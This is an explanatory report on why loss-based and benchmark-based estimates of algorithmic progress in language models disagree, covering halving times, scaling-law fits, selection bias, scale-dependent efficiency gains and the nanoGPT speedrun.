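# Why loss-based and benchmark-based estimates of algorithmic progress in language models disagree

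## What an estimate of algorithmic progress measures

Algorithmic progress in language models is the reduction over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. If developers use 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model one year, and can match it the next year with a third as many, algorithmic progress over that year was threefold. The rate affects how soon smaller laboratories can afford a capability that only the richest can afford now, and how much AI would keep improving if the supply of chips stopped growing. Researchers disagree about the rate. Studies that measure performance by how well a model predicts text estimate two- to threefold progress a year, while estimates based on test scores range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

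The estimates differ partly because of disagreement about facts and partly because the studies count different things, so it helps to define the terms before comparing the numbers.

### Compute and performance

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Many developers do not publish it, and researchers commonly estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would take about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train by this formula.

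That formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, including instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and can train a model to reason at length before it replies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. Better post-training raises a model's score but usually doesn't change the compute figure listed with it. Similarly, when a model is distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the compute that went into the stronger model is normally not counted in the distilled model's figure.

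Performance is harder to define than compute. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next, in text held out from training, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and gives the same information on another scale. A loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, as though the model were choosing at each step among 20 equally likely tokens. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) bases its estimate on perplexity scores, and most later work compares its results with that estimate.

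Few people want a model for its perplexity, so researchers also measure progress with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers can choose a fixed score on it, called a benchmark threshold, and find the least training compute that has been enough to reach that score. Some studies use a single test. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) works mainly with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. But models soon score near the top of a single test, which then can't measure further progress. One remedy is a capability index, which summarises a model's results on many benchmarks in a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one from 38 benchmarks. Another remedy is to score models by the length of task they can handle. *Forecasting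 AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this with a measure from the evaluation group METR. The measure is the time a human would need for the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

### The compute-equivalent gain

A training recipe is a combination of architecture, optimizer, data and training procedure. When a series of models is trained with the same recipe on increasing amounts of compute, plotting their performance against compute on a logarithmic scale gives a curve. A better recipe's curve lies further to the left, because it reaches the same performance with less compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between the two recipes' curves, expressed as a ratio. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain at C as f(C), where the new recipe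 with C/f(C) FLOP matches the performance of the old recipe with C FLOP.

Suppose the old recipe scores 40 on some index with 10^22 FLOP, 50 with 10^23 and 60 with 10^24, and the new recipe scores 50 with only 2 × 10^22. The gain at a score of 50 is 10^23 divided by 2 × 10^22, which is 5. Researchers also say that the new model has an effective compute of 10^23 FLOP, which is its actual compute times the gain. If the curves of score against the logarithm of compute are parallel, the improvement can also be measured as the vertical distance between them. With 10^23 FLOP the new recipe scores about 57, 7 points above the old one, because a factor of 5 is about 0.7 of a tenfold step on the logarithmic scale and each tenfold step adds 10 points.

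The curves may not be parallel. If the new recipe's score rises by 12.5 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 10, and it still reaches 50 at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, its gain is about 3 at a score of 40, 5 at a score of 50 and 8 at a score of 60. A gain that changes with compute is scale-dependent. Any study that reports a single multiplier has either measured the gain at one point or assumed that it is the same everywhere. Ho and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they made this assumption and lacked the data to test it.

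The definition also doesn't distinguish between causes, so better training data moves the curve just as a better architecture does. For this reason, Anson Ho uses the term "software progress" in a newsletter essay for the research group Epoch AI and calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. How much of the movement comes from data is still an open question. Patel and Han (2026) studied it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by scoring small models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

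The definition excludes the cost of running a finished model, so similar estimates do not necessarily confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known figures: a halving of training compute every eight months; a guess of about fourfold progress a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and an estimate of around threefold progress a year from a study of prices. The last figure is based on the falling price of using models, after corrections for competition and cheaper hardware. It could be exactly right and still be of little use for estimating how much compute training requires.

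### Yearly factors and halving times

The yearly rate is the factor that, compounded over the time between the two recipes, gives the total gain. If the new recipe in the example came out two years after the old one, the fivefold gain is a yearly factor of the square root of 5, or about 2.2.

Authors report rates in three different units, which makes the literature look more confusing than it is. Write r for the yearly factor by which required compute falls and h for the halving time in months. Then:

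- r = 2^(12/h)
- h = 12 / log2(r)
- orders of magnitude per year = log10(r)

An 8-month halving time means that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, or 0.45 orders of magnitude. A factor of 60 a year is 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a halving about every two months. These rates compound, so over three years the slower one reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 23 and the faster one by a factor of 216,000.

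A shorter halving time means a higher yearly factor, so the ends of a confidence interval swap when it is converted from one to the other. Ho and colleagues (2024) first gave a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, which converts to a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3. The conference version of the paper keeps the central estimate of about 8 months but gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or a yearly factor of 1.5 to 64. The upper end of that range now exceeds the fastest benchmark-based estimate that anyone seriously defends as a central figure.

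*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes two rates that are both called algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Anyone with release dates, scores and compute estimates can measure it. Frontier progress is how fast better recipes would raise the best achievable capability if compute stayed fixed. Measuring it requires a counterfactual, such as how well a 2012 recipe would have performed with more compute than anyone used in 2012, which researchers usually estimate by extrapolating from smaller models. The two rates can differ, for example because developers trying to match an existing model can train on its outputs. The catch-up rate is useful for predicting how quickly a dangerous capability will spread, while the frontier rate is useful for predicting what a surge of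 research effort could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

### The estimates

Work of this kind on neural networks began with image recognition. AlexNet was the leading image classifier of 2012. Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The compute needed halved every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold reduction per year.

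Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, pointed out that this result depends heavily on the chosen performance threshold, a problem that has persisted in later work. Algorithms look unimportant if the threshold is easy, because early models can reach it with a little more compute, but they seem to explain almost everything if it is hard, because early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute to reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the choice could change the estimated pace by around a factor of ten. They fitted a statistical model to many image classifiers and estimated that the compute needed halved every 9 months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months), or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year.

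For language models, the main estimates are as follows. The last column gives the factor by which required training compute falls each year.

| Study | Measure of performance | Period | Yearly factor (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Perplexity | 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.8–5.3, later 1.5–64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss | 2012–2023 | 2.1 (no overall range) |
| Patel and Han | OLMES benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) |
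| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.5 (2–40) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | 2022–2025 | about 3.5 (7.5 in total) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Index of 38 benchmarks | up to 2025 | 6 (1–50) |
| Scher | Index of 10 benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 (2–200) |

The range listed for Whitfill and colleagues comes from Anson Ho's compilation for Epoch AI, which rounds their central figure down to 3. Scher's 16 is a median across capability levels, and the 60 is a weighted mean. Scher's overall judgement is 20, with a range of 2 to 200. Mertens and colleagues report only a total gain, a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. The midpoints of their first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the compound annual gain is a factor of about 3.5.

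The ranges also express different kinds of uncertainty. The interval of 1 to 50 in the second Ho paper reflects how much the estimate changes with the family of models used to calibrate it. Scher's is an 80% interval of personal belief. Patel and Han's is by far the narrowest, but it describes noise within one set of small experiments, and they expect the true uncertainty about their model recipes to be larger than their error bars. Its narrowness therefore doesn't make it the best-established estimate.

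Three of the five benchmark studies in the table give rates of 3.5 or below, and one of these is the slowest estimate of all, so benchmarks do not consistently give faster rates than loss. An explanation has to cover both why the benchmark studies disagree so much with one another and why two of them give rates so far above the loss-based figures.

Mertens and colleagues offer a hint, because their data contain both a slow estimate and a very fast one. The gain of 7.5 is the improvement shared across the field. The least compute any model needed to score 15%, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and close to 8,000-fold when small developers were included. These figures come from the same benchmark and collection of models over roughly two years, but the typical model improved much more slowly than the most compute-efficient one.

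The perplexity records of Ho and colleagues also cover an earlier period, ending in 2023, when Scher's data begin. Some of the gap between 3 and 60 could therefore be a real change of pace, especially since training models to reason became common only after the perplexity records ended. Anson Ho, who led both of the Ho papers in the table, now guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year once post-training is counted, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho warns that the guess might be different on another day.

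## Estimates from records of perplexity

The figure of roughly threefold progress a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who compiled perplexity scores for about 400 language models. They took most of the scores from papers and evaluated 25 of the models themselves. The scores measure how well each model predicts the text in WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank. The two WikiText datasets share a test set of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank is mostly newspaper text. The team had the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training set size that the method needs for 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023. They used at most three models from any one paper and left out distilled models.

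The study inferred, from whatever models developers had published, how much of the fall in perplexity came from larger models and datasets and how much from better training recipes. It did not retrain any models using a 2012 recipe.

### From a scaling law to a halving time

The starting point is a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this one in 2022:

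L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model is, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from finite model size and finite data. The exponents a and b determine how quickly those terms shrink as N and D grow.

Ho and colleagues added time to this equation. They assumed that better recipes act as though the model and the dataset were larger than they are, by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year. If t is the number of years since a reference date, then:

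- effective parameters = N × e^(g_N × t)
- effective data = D × e^(g_D × t)

Putting these into the scaling law in place of N and D gives the augmented law:

L = E + (A/N^a) × e^(−a_year × t) + (B/D^b) × e^(−b_year × t)

In this equation, a_year is a × g_N and b_year is b × g_D, where g_N and g_D are the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Once all the constants are fitted to the 231 models, dividing a_year by a gives g_N, and dividing b_year by b gives g_D. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the halving time in years is ln 2 / (g_N + g_D).

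In the team's preferred version of the equation, b is 0.030 and b_year is 0.038, so effective data grows at a rate of about 1.27 a year. The rate for effective parameters is almost zero (−0.001 divided by 0.083). The two rates sum to about 1.25, which gives a halving time of 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. The team refitted the equation to random resamples of the data and got a median halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

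Taken literally, these constants mean that nearly all the progress came from using data better, rather than parameters. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho advises against relying on that split because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse it. The estimate of total progress was much more stable, but it still depends on dividing by a very small exponent. If b were 0.05 and the other constants stayed the same, the halving time would be about 11 months.

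The team compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out each language model in turn, fitting the equation to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing score. The preferred version has separate values of A and B for each test text, but one set of exponents and one rate of progress for all of them. It also sets E to zero, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Versions in which the exponents change over time predicted the missing scores almost as well, so the data aren't enough to tell whether better recipes multiplied everyone's compute by the same factor or helped large training runs more than small ones.

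### How firm the eight months are

Most people quote the "approximately 8 months" in the abstract rather than the 6.1 months from the preferred version of the equation. The abstract's figure is close to 7.5 months, the median when the team pooled results from many versions of the equation.

The interval widened from 5–14 months in the first version of the paper to 2–22 months in the conference version. Ho and colleagues call the later one a 90% interval in the abstract, but in the body they give it as 1.7 to 22.5 months and label it 95%. The abstract's label is probably right, since a footnote gives a wider range of 0.9 to 24.6 months for the same pooled estimate.

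Between the editions, the team rechecked the data, corrected errors, and changed how they pooled the results. They first pooled the ten best-predicting versions, many of which were near-duplicates with the same structure. Later they pooled one version of each structure, which better represents the disagreement between structures. But much of the apparent widening comes from the two abstracts reporting different intervals. The 5 to 14 months in the first abstract matches the interval for the preferred version alone, while the later abstract gives the pooled interval. The 95% interval for the preferred version widened from 4.5–14.3 months to 2.4–14.8, and the pooled one widened from 1.5–17.6 to 0.9–24.6.

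Parker Whitfill, who led the study of METR time horizons, later found a bug in the code. According to Epoch AI, it "didn't change the numbers very much".

The conference version also includes checks that vary one choice at a time. The last column converts each median to a yearly factor.

| Variation | Median halving time (months) | Interval | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 3.9 |
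| Many versions pooled | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 (90%) | 3.0 |
| Irreducible loss estimated, not set to zero | 5.4 | 2.4–10.8 (90%) | 4.7 |
| Adjustment for vocabulary size | 5.5 | 2.6–11.8 (90%) | 4.5 |
| Adjustment for similar models within a paper | 4.5 | 1.5–9.9 (90%) | 6.3 |
| Repeated data counted, with diminishing returns | 3.4 | 0.9–10.9 (95%) | 11.5 |
| Repeated data counted in full | 3.0 | 0.9–22.0 (95%) | 16 |

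The last two rows concern what counts as training data. Early developers often trained on the same small dataset many times, sometimes for 100 to 1,000 passes. The main analysis counts each token only once. Because repeated data helps less with each pass, counting every repetition in full is hard to defend, but discounting later repetitions is reasonable and gives a rate above tenfold a year. That estimate leaves out about 100 models for which the number of passes is unknown. Assuming a single pass for those models brings the median back to 5.8 months.

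Every other median in the table is shorter than the pooled median, so the perplexity data are compatible with rates as high as many benchmark-based estimates. The figure of "three times a year" is therefore less distinctive than it sounds.

### From a yearly rate to 22,000

Ho and colleagues also estimated the total gain from 2014, the year of the earliest model in their data with a known training compute, to 2023. A halving every 7.5 months makes 14.4 halvings in nine years, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. The total is very sensitive to rounding in the halving time. A halving every 8 months, or 2.8-fold progress a year, gives only about 11,600, so the paper's two most quoted numbers, 8 months and 22,000, don't quite match. Reaching 22,000 in nine years requires 3.0-fold progress a year.

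The team called this a naive extrapolation and noted that they saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also estimated the rate directly from the data, by looking for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a later model, it halved every 16.6 months. These are yearly factors of about 2.0 and 1.7, slower than every estimate in the table above. Each is based on a handful of models and depends on the choice of reference model, so the team trusted the equation more.

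The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, appeared in 2017. When the team added a term for it, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) at the scale of the largest training runs. That is about 23% of the total gain of 22,000 on a logarithmic scale.

The team estimates that physical compute grew even more, by around a million-fold, and attributes 60 to 95% of the performance improvement to scale. They also warn that their results are not compelling evidence that modern methods could train an extremely small model to match a much larger one. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with experiments and published estimates, but could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scales.

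### What a perplexity score depends on

Perplexity is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a passage of 1,000 words, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 4,000. If the first model treats each word as one token, its loss is 4 and its perplexity is about 55. If the second splits some words and gets 1,300 tokens, its loss is 3.08 and its perplexity is about 22. The second model looks far better, although both predicted the passage equally well. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes two common remedies, averaging over characters and averaging over bytes, but Ho and colleagues had to use the per-token scores that papers reported.

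They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, which helps show how much such details matter. In one case from before GPT-2, switching from whole words to pieces of words cut a model's perplexity by about 30% with no change of architecture, equivalent to more than three years of progress at that rate. Undoing some artefacts of WikiText's formatting lowered another model's perplexity by about 10%, or a year's worth.

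Perplexity also depends on the test text, and a model does better on Wikipedia articles if it has trained on Wikipedia. In a replication of a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a training set of fixed size reduced perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, equivalent to almost four years of progress at the same rate. Some of that improvement may carry over to other text, but a WikiText score alone can't show how much. Developers also began to give models more preceding text to work from. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the resulting drop in loss was 10 to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress, and they regard longer contexts as partly a form of algorithmic progress.

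They reply that perplexity fell too fast for changes in evaluation practice to explain. This answers the worry about slow drift in habits well, but it is weaker against one-time changes such as the switch to splitting text into pieces of words. A single change of that kind can shift measured perplexity as much as several years of progress, and the record covers only eleven years. Adjusting for vocabulary size barely moved the halving time, which is somewhat reassuring. But most of the models scored on any one text have vocabularies of similar size, as the team notes, so there was little difference to adjust for.

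By design, the estimate also excludes post-training and everything after 2023. The team checked whether progress changed pace during the period they studied by comparing progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced speed-up only for 2017, but say they could easily have missed smaller ones with the data they had.

### Selection bias

The augmented scaling law also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year, which Ho concedes in Epoch AI's newsletter is clearly false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines how differences between laboratories can bias the estimates. A laboratory can test its algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much compute to use for a large training run. If the quality of its algorithms influences that decision, the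 models in the record are not a fair sample, and the fitted exponents will be wrong.

Whitfill simplifies the equation by ignoring the irreducible loss and the size of the model, which leaves only data. Let e be the amount by which a laboratory's recipe is better or worse than the trend for its year, on a logarithmic scale. Then:

ln L = ln B − b × ln D − b_year × t − b × e

Nobody outside the laboratory can observe e, so researchers fit the equation without it. If laboratories with better recipes also use more data, the fit attributes some of the recipes' effect to data, and the estimate of b is too high. Because datasets also grew over time, the fit then attributes too much of the yearly improvement to data, and the estimate of b_year is too low. Both errors lower the estimated rate of progress, which is b_year divided by b. If laboratories with better recipes use less data, both errors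 reverse and the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill proves that the bias has the opposite sign to the correlation between e and ln D, provided that datasets grew, more data helps, algorithms improved and any negative correlation is not too strong.

Economic reasoning doesn't determine which case applies. The companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make the published estimate too low. But a company with much better algorithms may be able to release the leading model without much data, and so have no reason to use more.

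Whitfill's evidence comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers hold the recipe fixed and vary only the scale, so that selection can't occur. In those experiments, b is around 0.37. Whitfill cites around 0.04 from Ho and colleagues, and the conference version of their paper has 0.03. If the exponent is too low, the estimated rate of progress is too high, by a factor of about nine on Whitfill's "first-pass" estimate. This factor applies to the growth rate, not the yearly multiplier, so correcting for it would turn a halving time of 8 months into one of 6 years, and progress of 2.8-fold a year into about 12% a year. Ho called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

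There are other explanations for the small exponent. Ho and colleagues had noticed it and attributed it to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Two well-known scaling laws with very different exponents predict similar slopes over much of that range, so it is hard to tell them apart using models of that size. The irreducible loss, E, may matter too. In the controlled experiments, the exponent describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove. The preferred version of the augmented law sets E to zero, so its exponent describes the whole loss, which falls more slowly in proportion. The team gives this explanation little weight because their exponents hardly changed when they estimated E, though they admit that their data don't allow a plausible estimate of it.

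Selection probably leaves a good part of the gap between 0.03 and 0.37 unexplained. In Whitfill's equation, the average yearly fall in ln L is b times the yearly growth of ln D, plus b_year. Selection changes how the fit divides the fall between these two terms, but not their sum. If b is really 0.37 and not 0.03, the first term is larger than the fit implies by 0.34 times the yearly growth of ln D, and b_year must be smaller by the same amount. The fitted b_year was only 0.038, so the true value would be negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. They grew much faster than that, and a negative b_year would mean that recipes got worse throughout the 2010s, which is hard to believe.

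The same arithmetic shows that even a little selection could substantially distort the estimated growth rate. Suppose datasets grew by 50% a year and the true value of b was 0.06. Then b_year would be about 0.026, and the true growth rate would be about a third of the published one. A ninefold overstatement looks hard to defend on this evidence, but a small error in the exponent would be enough to produce a threefold one.

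Whitfill also ran a simulation with the actual dataset sizes and dates from the study, setting b to 0.37 and the true growth in data efficiency to 45% a year. The method estimated growth of 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of recipes and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend heavily on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume, and Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously. Whitfill also notes that the exponents could differ for "a great many reasons beyond selection bias". Gundlach and colleagues omit these caveats when they cite Whitfill as arguing that a correction may reduce estimated progress by about an order of magnitude.

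Whitfill argues that selection bias affects almost every attempt to infer algorithmic progress from models that developers chose to train, which includes most benchmark-based estimates. The bias is therefore a reason to distrust the size of both kinds of estimate, but it doesn't explain why some benchmark studies get much higher rates. Whitfill suggests that researchers could avoid it by finding something that changed how much compute laboratories used without affecting their algorithms, such as an unexpected chip shortage, or by running experiments in which they assign the compute and the recipe themselves.

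## Efficiency gains that grow with training compute

Ho and colleagues reached their 22,000-fold total by assuming that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested the total by training models with old and new recipes side by side. They found modest gains in small runs and concluded that most of the 22,000-fold gain appears only at large scale. If so, the rate of progress depends on how much compute the models used and which old recipe serves as the baseline.

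### Small models gained little

The team first ran ablations on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undoing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. This is an easy target that a Transformer can reach with about 10^15 FLOP. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the signals inside the network before each layer instead of after it. Replacing SGD, an older optimizer, with AdamW gave a 1.67-fold gain. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

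The combined gain from these changes was smaller than the product of the separate gains. When the team undid four changes at once to approximate the 2017 Transformer, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 that the separate results predicted. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard design for language models before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T. Undoing one component at a time therefore makes each one look more important than it was.

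The size of the shortfall depends on how the gains are estimated. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs. Individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9, so the evidence that the four Transformer changes overlap is weaker than it appeared from the first comparison.

The team took estimates for three other improvements from the literature: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the 7.9 from the small experiments gives about 76, which is still smaller than the 22,000 by a factor of 290.

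### Curves with different slopes

The second set of experiments varied the scale. The team trained LSTMs, 2017-style Transformers and modern Transformers of many sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached with a given amount of compute:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute, 1.9 is the irreducible loss, and A and a are constants for each design. The exponent a sets how quickly extra compute lowers the loss. It is 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The curves for the two Transformers are almost parallel, and the LSTM's is clearly flatter.

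If two curves have different exponents, no single number describes the distance between them. Setting their losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives:

gain = K × C^(a_new/a_old − 1)

In this formula, C is the new recipe's compute and K is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every level of compute. For the modern Transformer against the LSTM, the power is about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The measured gain over the LSTM rose from 7.9 to 29 as the team lowered the loss target. The gain shrinks at lower compute, and the fitted curves cross at around 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better design.

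The other gain that grows with scale comes from a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws implying that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, whose equation Ho and colleagues later adapted, found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, or about 3.2-fold each for ten times the compute. To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which used the same compute but a quarter of the data (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

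Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction, known as Chinchilla rebalancing, without training any models. They assumed Hoffmann's equation was correct and estimated how much compute a developer who followed Kaplan's advice would waste. Their formula gives almost no waste at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24, so developers had little reason to notice the mistake until their training runs were large.

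### From small runs to 2023

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold figure, the team extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate for a large training run in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold efficiency gain, Chinchilla rebalancing gives 3.7-fold, and the improvements that don't depend on scale give 2.6-fold. The total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total.

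The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The team suggests that data selection, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their exponents could account for the difference. But this comparison understates the gap, because the new total covers the eleven years from 2012, while Ho and colleagues calculated 22,000 for the nine years from 2014. If the compute needed halved every 8 months for eleven years, the gain would be about 93,000, which is 28 times the new total. Comparing the yearly rates is safer: 2.1 for the new estimate and 2.8 for Ho and colleagues.

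These figures come from the revised version of November 2026. The first version had a total of 6,930 and a yearly rate of 2.23. Gundlach and colleagues still give the 6,930 total in the abstract on the ICML conference site, and most commentary also quotes the older figures.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The largest Transformer run used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the curves have to hold over nearly five more orders of magnitude. The statistical errors on the exponents are at most 0.001, but they only describe how well the curves fit the small runs. The team also varied the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranges from 485 to 35,860, which corresponds to yearly rates of about 1.8 and 2.6, so the yearly rate is much less sensitive to the exponents than the total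 is.

The Transformer exponent has some outside support, since another group using the same tokenizer and slightly different data found values from 0.092 to 0.106. There is much less support for the LSTM exponent. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, but few have tried to do the same for LSTMs, so the team acknowledges that better settings might make the LSTM curve steeper and shrink the gap. They did check that a two-layer LSTM was worse than the one-layer version at every size they tried.

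Anson Ho accepted in Epoch AI's newsletter that scale dependence probably explains a good part of measured progress, but he objected to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". He asked for similar experiments with more compute, because the gains might grow differently at larger scales. The paper's revised version still relies on small runs, which took three days on eight GPUs of a 2017 design.

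Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from research at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This supports the idea that efficiency gains depend on scale, but it does not support the specific figure of 3,360.

### The baseline can create or remove progress

A gain that grows with compute causes a problem even if every measurement is exact. Suppose developers keep using the same modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts, but train it with about 3.5 times as much compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues take the gain from mixture-of-experts to be a constant factor of 2. The design therefore stays twice as efficient as a dense Transformer, which uses the whole network for every token, and the rate of progress is zero.

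Measured against an LSTM, the same models appear to improve by about 63% a year, because 3.5^0.39 is about 1.63. After five years, the gain over the LSTM would be more than 11 times the initial gain, although nobody had improved the training recipe. Both calculations are correct, but the second measures how much less efficient it would have been to keep using LSTMs, and that gap widens as training runs grow.

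Steven Byrnes uses this reasoning in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to argue that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. A reader fairly objected that the perplexity records contain models of different sizes from the same years, so a statistical fit should find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with equal compute. However, the effects of compute and time are harder to separate when the two rise together, and the same reader notes that they were strongly correlated. Some of the measured rate could therefore be growth in scale that was wrongly attributed to better recipes, but the records don't show how much.

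The zero in the example also depends on the mixture-of-experts gain staying at 2, and newer evidence suggests that the gain grows with compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies that found this pattern. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates are far apart, especially since the larger one is for the smaller amount of compute, but if either is right, Gundlach and colleagues understate both the total gain and the share of it that depends on scale.

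### Comparing 2012–2023 with 2023–2025

Scale may not explain the high benchmark-based rates, even though the models in those studies are much larger than most of the models in the perplexity records. The baseline argument mostly implies lower rates for benchmark studies. The loss study covers two big changes, the replacement of LSTMs by Transformers and the correction of Kaplan's rule. A benchmark study that starts in 2023 compares Transformers with other Transformers, after both changes. The remaining improvements that Gundlach and colleagues count amount to only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 17% a year over the six years from 2017 to 2023. If the two big changes drove the earlier rate and nothing similar followed, the later rate should be lower.

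Catch-up studies measure the least compute that any model has used to reach a given score. Training a larger model with the same recipe doesn't lower that amount, so the growth in the LSTM example can't inflate their results.

Benchmark-based estimates of progress could still increase with scale if newer training recipes have steeper scaling curves. Ho and colleagues assumed parallel curves in their study of 38 benchmarks, but examined this possibility in an appendix. If newer recipes do have steeper curves, a rate measured on the most capable models may not apply to weaker ones.

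The mixture-of-experts figures suggest how large this effect could be. If the whole field had switched from dense models within two years, a 7-fold gain would contribute a factor of 2.6 a year to the rate of progress, and a 20-fold gain a factor of 4.5. Both are large but well short of 16 or 60, and the contribution would end once the switch was complete unless compute kept growing. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence can't easily explain that improvement, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

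### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, measures progress with the scale, data and loss target held nearly constant. Contestants train a model with roughly 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. They must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

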